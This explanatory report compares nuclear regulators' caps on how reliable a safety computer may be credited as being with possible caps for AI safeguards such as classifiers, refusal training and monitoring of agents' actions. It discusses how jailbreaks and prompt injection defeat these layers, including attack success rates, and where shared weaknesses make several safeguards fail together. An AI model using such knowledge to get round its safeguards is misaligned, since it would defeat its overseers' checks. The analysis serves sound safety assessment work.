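# Regulatory ceilings on reliability credit as a model for AI safeguards

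## What is a ceiling on reliability credit, and what would it apply to in AI?

A ceiling on reliability credit is a limit on how reliable an operator may assume a protective device to be when arguing that a plant is safe, however well the device performs in tests. Nuclear regulators set such ceilings for the computers that shut reactors down. AI developers now rely on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, and an AI regulator could set similar limits for those.

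Suppose a reactor has a computer that drops the control rods into the core when temperature or pressure climbs too high. The company that runs the reactor tests the computer for months and concludes that it fails one time in a million. The regulator's inspectors find nothing wrong with the tests, but they still let the company claim only one failure in ten thousand. The computer is as reliable as before, but the company must make up the missing factor of a hundred elsewhere in its safety argument.

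The company and its tests are invented, but the limit is real. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) oversees Britain's nuclear sites. Its guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), gives one in ten thousand as the lowest failure probability that anyone can justifiably claim for a single computer-based safety system.

### The safety case and the sum inside it

The company makes its argument in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes it as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. In the example, the claim is that the reactor will shut down when it must, the argument is that the computer detects dangerous conditions and acts on them, and the evidence includes test results and design records. The operator writes and owns the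 safety case, and the regulator judges whether it is adequate.

A demand is an occasion on which a protective system has to act, here a fault that sends the temperature or pressure past its limit. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that the system fails to act on such an occasion. A system with a pfd of 10^-6 (one in a million) is more reliable than one with a pfd of 10^-4 (one in ten thousand). Reliability credit is the pfd that the regulator lets the operator use in the safety case. It can be higher than both the computer's true pfd, which nobody knows exactly, and the estimate that the tests support.

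Credit matters because the number of demands in a year, multiplied by the pfd, gives the number of unprotected demands in a year, meaning faults that occur when the protection is not working. Suppose the reactor has 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years.

| Pfd in the safety case | Unprotected demands a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 (the operator's figure) | 0.1 × 10^-6 = 10^-7 | 10 million years |
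| 10^-4 (the credited figure) | 0.1 × 10^-4 = 10^-5 | 100,000 years |

The difference between the two intervals matters to regulators, even though both sound long. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, has two boundaries for the yearly frequency of accidents at a site that kill a hundred people or more. The risk is unacceptable above 10^-5 a year, and inspectors should not press for further improvement below 10^-7 a year. If every unprotected demand in the example led to an accident of that size, the operator's own pfd would put the plant on the lower boundary and the credited pfd would put it on the upper one. The operator could recover the factor of a hundred by making the faults rarer, adding a second protective system, or changing the plant so that an unprotected demand does less damage.

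A pfd also needs a level of confidence. A best estimate has 50% statistical confidence. A high-confidence figure has 95 to 99%, so the true value is very unlikely to be worse. ONR expects high-confidence figures when an operator makes claims for a protection computer, and its limit of 10^-4 is a high-confidence figure. The probabilistic model of the whole plant uses best estimates, which the regulator also prefers to compare with its risk boundaries. A real assessment would therefore be somewhat more favourable to the operator than the example above.

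Regulators routinely discount reliability claims without setting a ceiling. One of ONR's general principles is that a claim should take account of how novel the equipment is, how much relevant experience exists and how uncertain the operating conditions are. Under that principle, a claim gets more credit as the evidence for it improves. A ceiling also sets a maximum, beyond which more testing of the same kind adds no credit.

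### Why computers get special treatment

A pump that seizes because a bearing has worn out has failed at random. An identical pump next to it will probably still run, so a second pump makes a total loss of pumping much less likely. Software does not wear out. It usually fails because of a systematic fault, a design flaw that causes a failure every time the triggering conditions occur. ONR explains that a second copy of the program gives limited help because both copies may receive the same inputs.

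Trained models have a version of the same problem. Many models generate text partly at random, so an attack may work on one try and fail on the next. But a wording that usually gets past a classifier will usually get past every copy of it.

A common cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several systems. The plainest case is two copies of a faulty program, but two different programs can also fail together if their programmers worked from the same mistaken specification. The usual remedy is diversity, which means reaching the same objective by different means. For example, a reactor can shut down on either high pressure or high temperature, so that a fault in handling one signal leaves the other intact. This example comes from the glossary of the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of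 regulators and technical bodies from nine countries.

Diversity is a matter of degree. For software, ONR looks at the programming language, support software, design and people involved, and it expects an operator to lower its reliability claim if two supposedly diverse systems share any of these. Few AI safeguards would do well in such an assessment. For example, two classifiers trained on the same collection of attacks share the gaps in that collection.

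### How developers protect a deployed model

Safety cases have begun to appear in AI. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The safeguards it describes are reasonably typical of those a company uses to protect a model it runs on its own servers.

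A user first has to open an account, and identity checks make it hard for someone with a ban to open another. An input classifier, a separate model, then reads every request and rejects those it classifies as harmful. Requests that pass go to the assistant, which the developer has trained to refuse requests that might help someone cause the harm in question. If the assistant answers anyway, an output classifier reads the request and the answer together and can block the answer. Users who keep making suspicious requests face a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its training should prevent, and retrains the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it learns about.

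*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research with an advisory panel from 30 countries, adds that a monitor can watch the model's internal computations, or read the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Some developers of agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, require the user to confirm a plan before the agent carries it out. The survey describes the general strategy as defence in depth, or layered defence, which uses several safeguards in series so that harm requires all of them to fail. Most of the layers exist only while the developer runs the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without the developer's classifiers or account checks, and can often train away its refusals.

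Applying the nuclear calculation to these safeguards requires deciding what counts as a demand and as a failure for each one. The table gives one reasonable set of definitions.

| Safeguard | Demand | Failure on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits and identity checks | A person whom the developer has barred, or would bar, tries to get access | The person gets a working account |
| Input classifier | A harmful request arrives | The request goes through to the model |
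| Refusal training | A harmful request reaches the model | The model gives real help |
| Output classifier | The model produces a harmful answer | The answer reaches the user |
| Account monitoring | A user makes repeated attempts at misuse | The account stays open |
| Action monitoring | An agent starts a harmful or unauthorised action | The action goes ahead without a block or a timely alarm |

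The rows use different units. Some demands are requests, one is an answer, and others are people or accounts, so the pfds must be converted to a common unit before they can be multiplied together. The output classifier also has to act only on requests that have already got past the input classifier and the refusal training, so its pfd on ordinary harmful requests may be a poor guide to its pfd on those.

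Reporting a pfd for an AI safeguard also requires a definition of failure. A reactor either shuts down or does not, but an AI model can give a partial answer. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. Someone has to choose the score at which an answer starts to count as a failure.

What counts as one demand is also open to choice, and the choice can change the result several times over. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time with prompt injection, which uses specially designed inputs to get round a model's safeguards. The figures come from AI developers and cover major models released up to July 2025. If the ten tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. The same protection would then have a pfd of about 0.07 if a demand is a single try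 and about 0.5 if a demand is an attacker with ten tries, and a safety case could include either figure.

A pfd also excludes false alarms. A classifier that blocked every request would have a pfd of zero, but nobody would use the product. Reactor operators call this problem spurious actuation, meaning a shutdown when nothing is wrong. These shutdowns cost money and can themselves cause faults.

### Two things a ceiling could apply to

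A regulator that wanted ceilings for AI could have either of two targets in mind, and they differ enough to need separate arguments.

One is the learned component inside an otherwise conventional system. The component's behaviour comes from training on data instead of from a programmer's instructions. For example, a warehouse robot might use a vision model to detect people in its path. A demand occurs when somebody steps in front of the robot, and a failure occurs when the model doesn't detect them. If the model also steers the robot, it works continuously, and engineers would count its dangerous failures per year instead of per demand. The rest of the robot is ordinary machinery, so its designers can limit its speed or fit a bumper switch that cuts the power on contact. They can also watch the warehouse and draw up an operational profile, a list of the kinds of demand the system meets and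 how often each occurs.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software holds that its positions still apply when artificial intelligence, including machine learning, is considered for a nuclear power plant. It has said little beyond that, and none of the document's 26 chapters is devoted to machine learning. Still, applying a ceiling to the robot's vision model would be only a modest step from existing practice, with a trained model in place of a written program.

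The other target is the AI safeguard, a measure that stops a general-purpose AI system from causing harm or stops people from using it to cause harm. Here the hazard is the model's own ability, and many of the demands on the safeguard come from people who choose their words to get past it. The situations it must handle are not confined to a known setting such as a warehouse floor, and an operational profile drawn up in one month may be wrong by the next. Many of these safeguards, such as classifiers, are also trained models, so the distinction between the two targets depends more on the job and the surroundings than on the technology. Others, such as identity checks and fixed limits on what an agent may do, need no trained model.

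ONR also distinguishes safety systems, which a nuclear plant has solely for protection, from safety-related systems, which do an operational job and also provide a safety benefit. A classifier that only screens requests looks like a safety system. Refusal training looks more like a safety-related system, because the network that refuses also writes the useful answers and is the source of the danger. A regulator who followed the nuclear pattern closely would have reason to treat classifiers and refusal training differently.

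A ceiling also needs a quantity to limit, and AI safety cases do not always include a pfd. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer measures how long a red team, whose job is to defeat the safeguards, takes to get harmful requests answered. A model of would-be attackers then converts those hours into an estimate of risk. Because credit in this case is measured in time and effort, a regulator would have to cap the hours or the final reduction in risk, or require developers to report a pfd as well.

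The question for AI regulators is whether to refuse credit beyond a fixed figure, whatever the test results. Suppose a developer tests its classifier on 100,000 harmful requests and it catches every one. Under a ceiling of, say, 10^-2, the regulator would still count the classifier as missing one harmful request in a hundred, and the developer would have to justify releasing the model on other grounds.

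## What do nuclear regulators cap, and why?

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the 10^-4 limit on a single protection computer and three less familiar limits on reliability credit. These cover a computer system that nobody has properly justified, a group of weak systems that act on the same fault, and each of three safety classes. All four limits are in ONR's guide on computer-based safety systems. ONR published the guide's seventh issue in December 2023 without technical changes and plans the next major review for December 2026.

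### From three in ten to one in ten thousand

An operator who installs a computer-based system without a robust justification can claim a pfd no better than about 3 × 10^-1, so the safety case has to assume that the system fails on nearly one demand in three. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, covers systems with a pfd below 10^-1. ONR set its threshold a little above that limit so that any claim near 10^-1 would clearly fall within its own assessment procedure.

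To claim a lower pfd, the operator has to make a case in two parts. The first, which ONR calls production excellence, shows that the supplier followed good practice from the first specification to commissioning and tested every function. For the second, independent confidence building, people outside the supplier's team examine the finished product, preferably with different methods. Strong evidence in one part can reduce what ONR expects in the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, re-examine the production process for similar errors, and then repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

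The reliability that can then be claimed depends on the system's class. Nuclear engineers sort safety functions into categories A, B and C by importance, and a system that performs category A functions normally belongs to class 1. IEC 61508 grades development methods into four safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 corresponds to a pfd between 10^-2 and 10^-1, SIL 2 to one between 10^-3 and 10^-2, and so on up to SIL 4. ONR combines the two schemes as follows, with every figure at high confidence.

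| Class | Methods ONR initially expects | Pfd the operator can claim at first | Limit after further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SIL 4 | 10^-4 | 10^-4 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 10^-2 | 10^-3 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 10^-1 | 10^-2 |

In each row, the operator starts with the worst pfd in the band that IEC 61508 attaches to those methods. In classes 2 and 3, more work can improve the figure. For example, an operator might justify 10^-2 for a class 3 system by rigorously applying the full range of SIL 1 methods and adding some from SIL 2. In class 1, the starting figure is also the limit, so an operator who uses the strictest methods in the standard can claim only the worst pfd in their band. Only class 1 has a ceiling in the full sense under ONR's scheme, because an operator who needs more from a class 2 or class 3 system can build it to a higher class.

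The group limit applies to low-integrity computers that are not purely for protection, such as control systems. If several of them could stop the same fault from developing, their combined claim should be no better than about 10^-1. Suppose a fault would arise once a year and three control computers could each correct it. Multiplying a credit of 10^-1 for each would imply that the protection system is needed once in 1,000 years, whereas ONR's limit implies that it is needed once every ten years.

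That difference affects the design of the protection system. If the operator wants no more than one unprotected demand in 100,000 years, the protection system needs a pfd of 10^-2 with the multiplied credit, which a class 2 system can provide, but 10^-4 under the group limit, which calls for class 1. ONR worries that operators will combine small credits into a large one, although a shared software fault could make all the computers fail together. An operator who needs more credit than 10^-1 from such a group may have to treat each computer as a safety system and justify it by the full procedure.

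### Where the limit gives way

ONR allows one exception to the 10^-4 limit. In particular circumstances, operators may use a best estimate below 10^-4 in the probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) of the whole plant, and inspectors then examine the arguments for it. The limit still applies to the assessment of the computer itself.

The exception allows less than it appears to, because the same evidence supports different figures at different levels of confidence. About 46,000 failure-free tests support a failure probability of 10^-4 at 99% confidence and about 1.5 × 10^-5 at 50%. An analysis that used pessimistic figures for the computers and best estimates for the pumps and valves would also exaggerate the computers' share of the risk. An AI regulator would also have to choose whether a ceiling on a classifier applies only to the assessment of the classifier or also to the developer's estimate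 of total risk.

ONR ties the limit to current techniques and accepts that advances in software engineering could one day support a lower figure, subject to assessment. It does not specify which advances would be enough.

The principles behind the guide are under revision too. ONR consulted on them from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expects to publish the final version in December (ONR, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). The revision responds in part to an independent taskforce that found British nuclear regulation overly complex and not proportionate enough, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). ONR's consultation document (2026) has a section on programmable safety systems, so the principle behind the computer guide is under discussion.

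### Sizewell B

The best-known British example of these limits is Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk. Its safety case needed a pfd of 10^-7 for reactor protection as a whole, far lower than ONR would credit to one computer. The plant has two protection systems, a primary one that runs on a computer and a secondary one made of simple hardware. ONR describes the usual split of the requirement as 10^-3 from the primary system and a more demanding 10^-4 from the secondary, which multiply to 10^-7.

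Multiplication gives the right answer only if the two systems fail independently. The exact formula is

P(both fail) = P(primary fails) × P(secondary fails, given that the primary has failed).

If the two systems fail independently, the last term is the secondary system's ordinary pfd of 10^-4. If they instead share a weakness, and the secondary fails on one in ten of the demands that defeat the primary, the product is 10^-3 × 10^-1 = 10^-4. This is a thousand times worse, although neither system's own pfd has changed. All the secondary's failures would occur on demands that the primary also misses.

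The operator justified the multiplication by arguing that the secondary system was simple hardware. A wiring fault in a hardware device and a coding fault in a computer are unlikely to cause failures on the same demand. The argument would be much harder to make for two computers. Despite significant research, ONR considers it an open question how to show that two complex computer-based systems will not tend to fail on the same demands. Where a function needs a pfd below 10^-4, ONR expects the second line of protection to be a simple hardware system.

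An operator can still propose two different computers as a special case. Each must pass the full two-part procedure. The operator must also commission an independent assessment of everything that could make both computers fail together, review precedents and relevant research, and use different functions and equipment in the two.

### The regulators' common position

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software similarly says that regulators should treat a claim below 10^-4 for a single software-based system with "extreme caution". This advice is in its software reliability chapter, which applies only where a plant has numerical reliability targets. The wording is softer than ONR's because an operator can still try to make such a claim. The 2026 revision includes the chapter, but the task force did not update it for that revision.

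The task force is stricter about combinations of systems. It does not let operators reach high reliability by combining several low-reliability computers, such as four systems with a pfd of 10^-1 in place of one with 10^-4, even though multiplying the four figures also gives 10^-4. It wants each of the diverse systems to have software of the highest possible quality, to reduce the chance that errors remain in any of them. In its chapter on diversity, it adds that different designs cannot make up for missing evidence that each system meets its own specification.

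These two rules are common positions, meaning the members adopted them unanimously. The task force marks other advice as recommended practice, which most members support but may not follow systematically. It recommends keeping claims low for complex computers such as control systems and getting the necessary risk reduction from simpler protection systems. It also recommends that when a computer performs several functions with different targets, all of its software meet the requirements for the most demanding function, unless the operator can show that the functions are independent.

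### Why the credit stops

One of the works ONR cites for its 10^-4 limit is *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). It is the report of a study group that an official advisory committee on nuclear safety set up in 1995, chaired by Bev Littlewood, a professor of software engineering. The group thought that computers could make nuclear plants safer and noted that their record in safety-critical roles had been good. But it worried about the difficulty of showing, before a plant went into service, that a particular program would be reliable enough.

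One reason for the caps is that software can become too complicated for people to understand fully. Because software is flexible, designers who replace a hardware device with a computer tend to add functions, sometimes more than the job needs. Other designers use software for tasks that no hardware device ever performed. ONR applies the same reasoning to the self-checks that computers run to detect hardware faults. It tells inspectors to reject any claim that these checks catch 100% of faults, because nobody can have high confidence of that in a complex system.

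Design faults are another reason for the caps. Littlewood and colleagues held that regulators must assume design faults even in surprisingly small programs. They thought errors in the requirements, made at the very start of a project, generally did the most damage. Tests that compare a program with its specification will not find an error in the specification itself.

Engineers also learn less from testing software than from testing most physical structures. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that responds correctly to readings of 90 and 110 degrees may fail at 100 if that reading leads it into a faulty part of the code. The study group attributed this to the discontinuity of digital logic, which limits what successful tests can show about later behaviour and makes the effect of a change hard to predict. According to an earlier text of the same report, the Advisory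 Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations' *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), designers can expect to have failure rates for hardware components that break down in operation. But the study group called reliability estimates "problematic" for the design faults that remain in hardware or software.

Using two different programs is not a sure way around this, because nobody can reliably measure how different their failures will be. In the usual method, N-version programming, separate teams write programs from one specification without communicating. The teams will copy any mistake in the specification, and the task force points out that they may also struggle with the same hard parts of the problem. Research it cites shows that designers cannot always assume the programs will fail independently. Shared equipment can also undo the separation, for example if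 the primary and secondary protection systems use the same model of digital sensor.

Littlewood and colleagues therefore called claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they rest on complete independence between software systems. They still listed diversity among the promising techniques for further study. For its 777 airliner, Boeing used diversity where it could not see or control how a supplier made a component. It chose components made with different technologies, had them vote on the result, and employed people with different training.

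All these grounds concern accidental failure. ONR handles deliberate attack mainly through separate security controls.

### Is 10^-4 more than a judgement?

These arguments explain why reliability credit should have a limit, but not why the limit should be 10^-4. They would support a limit of 10^-3 almost as well. Neither ONR's paragraph on the limit nor the chapter by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software derives the figure from a calculation. The task force accepts that nobody can precisely measure the reliability of a computer-based system and that estimates usually come from expert judgement.

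The published support for the figure is also less varied than it appears. ONR cites the study group, the common position, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the nuclear standard IEC 61226. But the task force bases its caution on a review of nuclear standards, including IEC 61226, and ONR is a member of the task force. The agreement shows that the nuclear profession has settled on 10^-4, but it does not amount to four separate findings.

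The best reply to the objection is the study group's own reasoning. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that safety cases should not require more than that. On this view the limit describes what an operator can prove, so measuring the true failure rate of one excellent program would not settle where the limit belongs. That depends on how low a figure a determined operator can support with practicable evidence, which testing can roughly establish. A 10^-4 claim needs tens of thousands of failure-free tests, which is feasible for a reactor trip computer, and each further factor of ten needs ten times as many.

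However, the study group's conclusion on this point contains no figure, and the group also suggested a different remedy. It noted that confidence in assessments of software is usually lower than for conventional engineering, and it wanted regulators to define how much confidence an adequate safety case needs. A regulator could follow that advice with case-by-case discounts and no ceiling. A fixed number is cruder, but it is easier to enforce, and it protects inspectors from being misled by a long test record that rests on a mistaken assumption.

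A drawback of such a crude cap is that a short program that trips the reactor when one temperature passes a limit can get no more credit than the most that a far larger one can get. ONR takes complexity into account only by giving complex systems less credit. Custom probably plays a part in the caps too. The study group found evidence that a safety case from one British industry might not be acceptable in another, but could not yet explain why.

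Two features of nuclear regulation reduce the harm a badly set ceiling could do. The task force requires operators to calculate how much the plant's risk changes when the reliability targets change. If the risk hardly changes when the computer's pfd goes from 10^-4 to 10^-3, the exact ceiling matters little. ONR also wants the case for software to rest mainly on how people designed, built and checked it, with numbers in support. An AI regulator that adopted the ceiling without an equivalent of the two-part procedure would rely on the number far more heavily than ONR does.

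### American practice

In the United States, regulators rely more on required diversity than on a numerical ceiling. Broadly, the applicant has to assume that a common fault disables the protection software during an accident, then show that the plant would still cope by other means. This analysis doesn't require anyone to agree on the software's pfd first. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has published a method for analysing diversity and defence in depth in reactor protection systems, and ONR refers its inspectors to it.

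The NRC has regularly attended the task force's meetings since 2009 and republishes the common position as a technical report. According to the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, the NRC considers the document a valuable reference for improving its own guidance but does not endorse it for regulatory use.

The two approaches often lead to the same equipment. In Britain, an operator who needs a pfd below 10^-4 will normally add a simple hardware backup to the computer, as at Sizewell B. An American applicant may well build something similar after finding that the plant could not withstand a software failure. The British operator needs the backup because the computer alone cannot be credited with enough reliability, while the American applicant needs it because losing the computer would have unacceptable consequences, however unlikely that loss may be.

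## How low a failure rate can testing support?

The most direct evidence for a low pfd is a long run of tests without a failure. The length of the run limits how low a pfd it can support.

A system that fails on one demand in a hundred has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10^-2, and it passes n tests in a row with probability 0.99^n. For 100 tests that is about 37%, so passing them all proves little. For 459 tests it is just under 1%, and a system with a higher pfd would be even less likely to pass them all. If a system passes all 459, engineers therefore claim a pfd below 10^-2 with 99% confidence.

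The same reasoning works for any pfd p and any confidence C. The run has to be long enough that (1 − p)^n is no more than 1 − C, and taking logarithms gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Pfd to support | Tests without failure, 99% confidence | 95% confidence | 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 459 | 299 | 69 |
| 10^-3 | 4,603 | 2,995 | 693 |
| 10^-4 | 46,050 | 29,956 | 6,932 |
| 10^-6 | 4.6 million | 3.0 million | 690,000 |

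A failure during the run increases the number of tests needed to support the same claim. The tester now has to rule out a lucky run with one failure as well as one with none, so the condition becomes (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C. For 10^-4 at 99% confidence, the number of tests rises from 46,050 to about 66,400 with one failure and about 84,000 with two.

The tester also has to set the length of the run in advance. Someone who plans 46,050 tests and extends the run to 66,400 only if one of them fails gives the system two chances to pass. A system with a pfd of exactly 10^-4 then passes about 1.6% of the time instead of 1%.

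After a failure, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to discard the record and start again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed this in a 1997 analysis, cited by Salako and Muhammad (2025) in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

### What the formula takes for granted

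Tests must match the operational profile. Suppose 90% of a reactor's demands in service are slow losses of pressure and 10% are sudden ones, and the protection computer handles every slow loss but misses one sudden loss in 1,000. Its pfd in service is 10^-4. If only 1% of the test cases are sudden losses, the expected failure rate in testing is 10^-5. ONR therefore wants testers to select cases at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs.

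The tests also have to be independent. A computer that keeps a value in memory from one test to the next may pass or fail because of an earlier test, so ONR expects every test to start with the system in the same state. The tested configuration has to match the one in service, and a new version of the software needs new tests. ONR limits the method to systems that act on demand, which would exclude a model that steers a robot continuously.

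Testers also need a way to tell a pass from a failure, which they call an oracle. ONR warns that building one can be a challenge even for a reactor's computers. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software lists as one assumption of statistical testing that the oracle would detect any failure.

Reactor tests are slow to prepare and run. Temperatures and pressures must vary as they would in a real fault, and producing these conditions may require a plant simulator that itself needs validation. If each simulated fault lasted ten minutes, 46,050 tests would occupy one test rig for about 320 days. The 4.6 million tests needed for a failure rate of 10^-6 would take almost 90 years.

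### The argument of 1993

Some industries want far lower failure rates than nuclear regulators credit to a computer. If a flight-control computer may fail no more than once in a billion hours, then by the same arithmetic, showing this with 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion hours of operation without failure, or roughly 525,000 years. With a thousand computers running side by side, the test would take about 525 years.

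Salako and Muhammad cite Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the standard reference for this argument, to support the claim that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software goes further, stating that current techniques cannot demonstrate it.

Extrapolating from a good record does not help much. If an assessor starts with no view and treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the chance that a system with n successes and no failures also handles the next m demands is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). A system that has handled 46,000 demands without failure has about an even chance of handling the next 46,000, and about one chance in a hundred of handling the next 4.6 million.

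The argument covers only test evidence, but an assessor usually also knows things like how the developers worked and how similar systems have performed. Salako and Muhammad cite works including Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also from 1993, for using Bayesian inference to ease the difficulty.

### Adding evidence from before the tests

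A 99% confidence level from the formula does not mean a 99% chance that the system is good enough. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 systems have a pfd of exactly 10^-4, which is not good enough, and the other ten never fail. About ten of the 990 will pass 46,050 tests by luck. The ten perfect systems will also pass, so about half of the systems that pass will not be good enough.

Bayesian inference takes the mix into account. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of the pfd, and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior covers infinitely many values, and hardly anyone could justify all of it. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two statements about the prior from the assessor, then uses the prior that fits them and gives the most pessimistic answer.

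Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review a basic version. Before the tests, the assessor has confidence θ that the developers reached an engineering goal, a pfd of ε or lower. The regulator requires only a less demanding pfd of b. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where a system is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n tests without failure, the confidence that the pfd is no higher than b is at least

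θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

If the goal is 10^-5, the requirement is 10^-4 and the assessor is 90% confident that the developers met the goal (θ = 0.9), the formula requires about 26,600 tests for 99% confidence that the requirement is met, compared with 46,050 without the prior evidence. The saving depends heavily on θ.

| Prior confidence that the pfd is 10^-5 or lower | Failure-free tests for 99% confidence in 10^-4 |
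|---|---|
| 10% | 75,500 |
| 50% | 51,100 |
| 90% | 26,600 |
| 99% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out only 50% confident needs more tests than the classical formula requires, while one who starts out 99% confident needs none, because the prior alone supports the claim. How the assessor sets θ therefore matters a great deal. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, suggests starting with the fraction of similar systems, with similar evidence of being free of safety faults, that turned out to be free of them after long use. The assessor should then allow for doubts about the data, and can gain confidence from simulated driving without failures. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) concludes that fairly high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount, provided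 that all the tests use the same version of the software.

Prior evidence does not change how the number of tests needed grows as the claimed pfd falls. To claim 10^-6 in the same way, the assessor would need 90% confidence in a pfd of 10^-7 and still have to run 2.7 million tests.

The conservative method also requires many more tests after a failure. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, the claim is a 99% chance that the system will handle its next 46 demands. An assessor who treats all pfds as equally likely needs 4,602 tests without failure, or 9,229 in total if one fails. With only a partial description of the same prior, the conservative method needs about 40,000 without failure and about 63,000 with one. For some vaguer descriptions, no number of later successes can make up for a single failure. In these cases the assessor has said only that the pfd probably lies within a certain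 range, so the worst case puts it at the top of that range. If that value is too high for the claim, further testing cannot help.

This strictness can require much more testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) considers a case in which testers observe 43 fatalities, and the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the others. The paper justifies the extra miles on grounds of public safety, because the other priors contain optimistic assumptions that their users may not notice.

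Salako and Zhao found that when an assessor doubts that test results are independent and starts with too little confidence, a long run of successes can eventually lower that confidence. In some cases, a run with no failures supports less confidence than a run with a few. One explanation is that a system whose failures come in rare clusters can also have a long run of successes before the first cluster.

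### Learned components

Prior evidence is harder to find for a trained model, because small changes to an input can change the model's answer and the range of possible inputs is enormous. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) raised this objection to the Bayesian models developed for ordinary software in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They proposed a method that draws more information from the test data and estimates the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input, their counterpart to the pfd.

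The method divides the space of possible inputs into small cells. Each cell has to be small enough that everything in it has the same correct label, so the authors set the size by finding the closest pair of examples with different labels. They then estimate how likely a real input is to fall in each cell, based on how densely the collected data lie there. Next they try random inputs inside the cell and count the share that the classifier gets wrong. The overall failure probability is the sum over all cells of

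(probability that an input falls in the cell) × (failure probability in the cell).

For example, three cells might receive inputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and have failure probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. The weighted sum is 0.0077. A plain average of the failure probabilities would be 0.020, because it would give the rarest and worst cell the same weight as the others.

Dong and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data consisting of points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. They estimated a failure probability of 0.489%, with an upper bound of 0.490% at 97.5% confidence. The classifier's error on ordinary test data was 1.8%, nearly four times as high. They took this kind of gap as a sign that the classifier was robust, meaning small changes to an input rarely changed its answer.

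But the narrow bound does not account for possible errors in the method's assumptions. Many cells contain no data, so nobody knows their correct label. The method assigns one by letting the classifier vote on random inputs from the cell. A classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell would therefore count as right there. The paper acknowledges that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions.

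Images cause another problem, since the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method for images uses a second network to compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers, estimates the profile from those, and tests only a sample of cells. It was applied to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and to a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. It ignores errors in the estimates for each cell, which requires assuming that sampling the cells causes most of the uncertainty.

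The difficulties the paper lists as unsolved include learning the operational profile from sparse data and building an accurate oracle. Developers often collect equal amounts of training data for each category, so the data is a poor guide to what the system will meet in use. The paper describes self-driving cars as an easier case because companies have recorded millions of miles of road tests.

The method also assumes that successive inputs are independent. A camera that films the same difficult scene for fifty frames can produce fifty related errors. Later work by Salako and Zhao addresses this kind of dependence, but their model covers sequences of passes and failures in general and does not provide the missing labels.

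### A classifier for harmful requests

The inputs to a classifier that reads text would be hard to divide into cells. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a harmful one, so even a very small cell may contain both. The developer can still use a plain run of tests. The demands here come from ordinary users who ask for something harmful in their own words and don't try to get past the classifier.

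Classifier tests are fast and cost almost nothing to run. At 100 requests a second, a developer can finish 4.6 million in about 13 hours. Reactor engineers could never test this quickly or cheaply. With such tests, it might seem possible to support a failure rate of 10^-6.

Representative harmful requests are scarce. Suppose that one request in 100,000 from ordinary users is harmful in the relevant sense. The developer would have to search about 46 million requests to find 459 harmful ones, and about 4.6 billion to find 46,050. It cannot use the classifier to search, because the test has to include the requests that the classifier misses. If it uses another model, the sample will leave out whatever that model misses.

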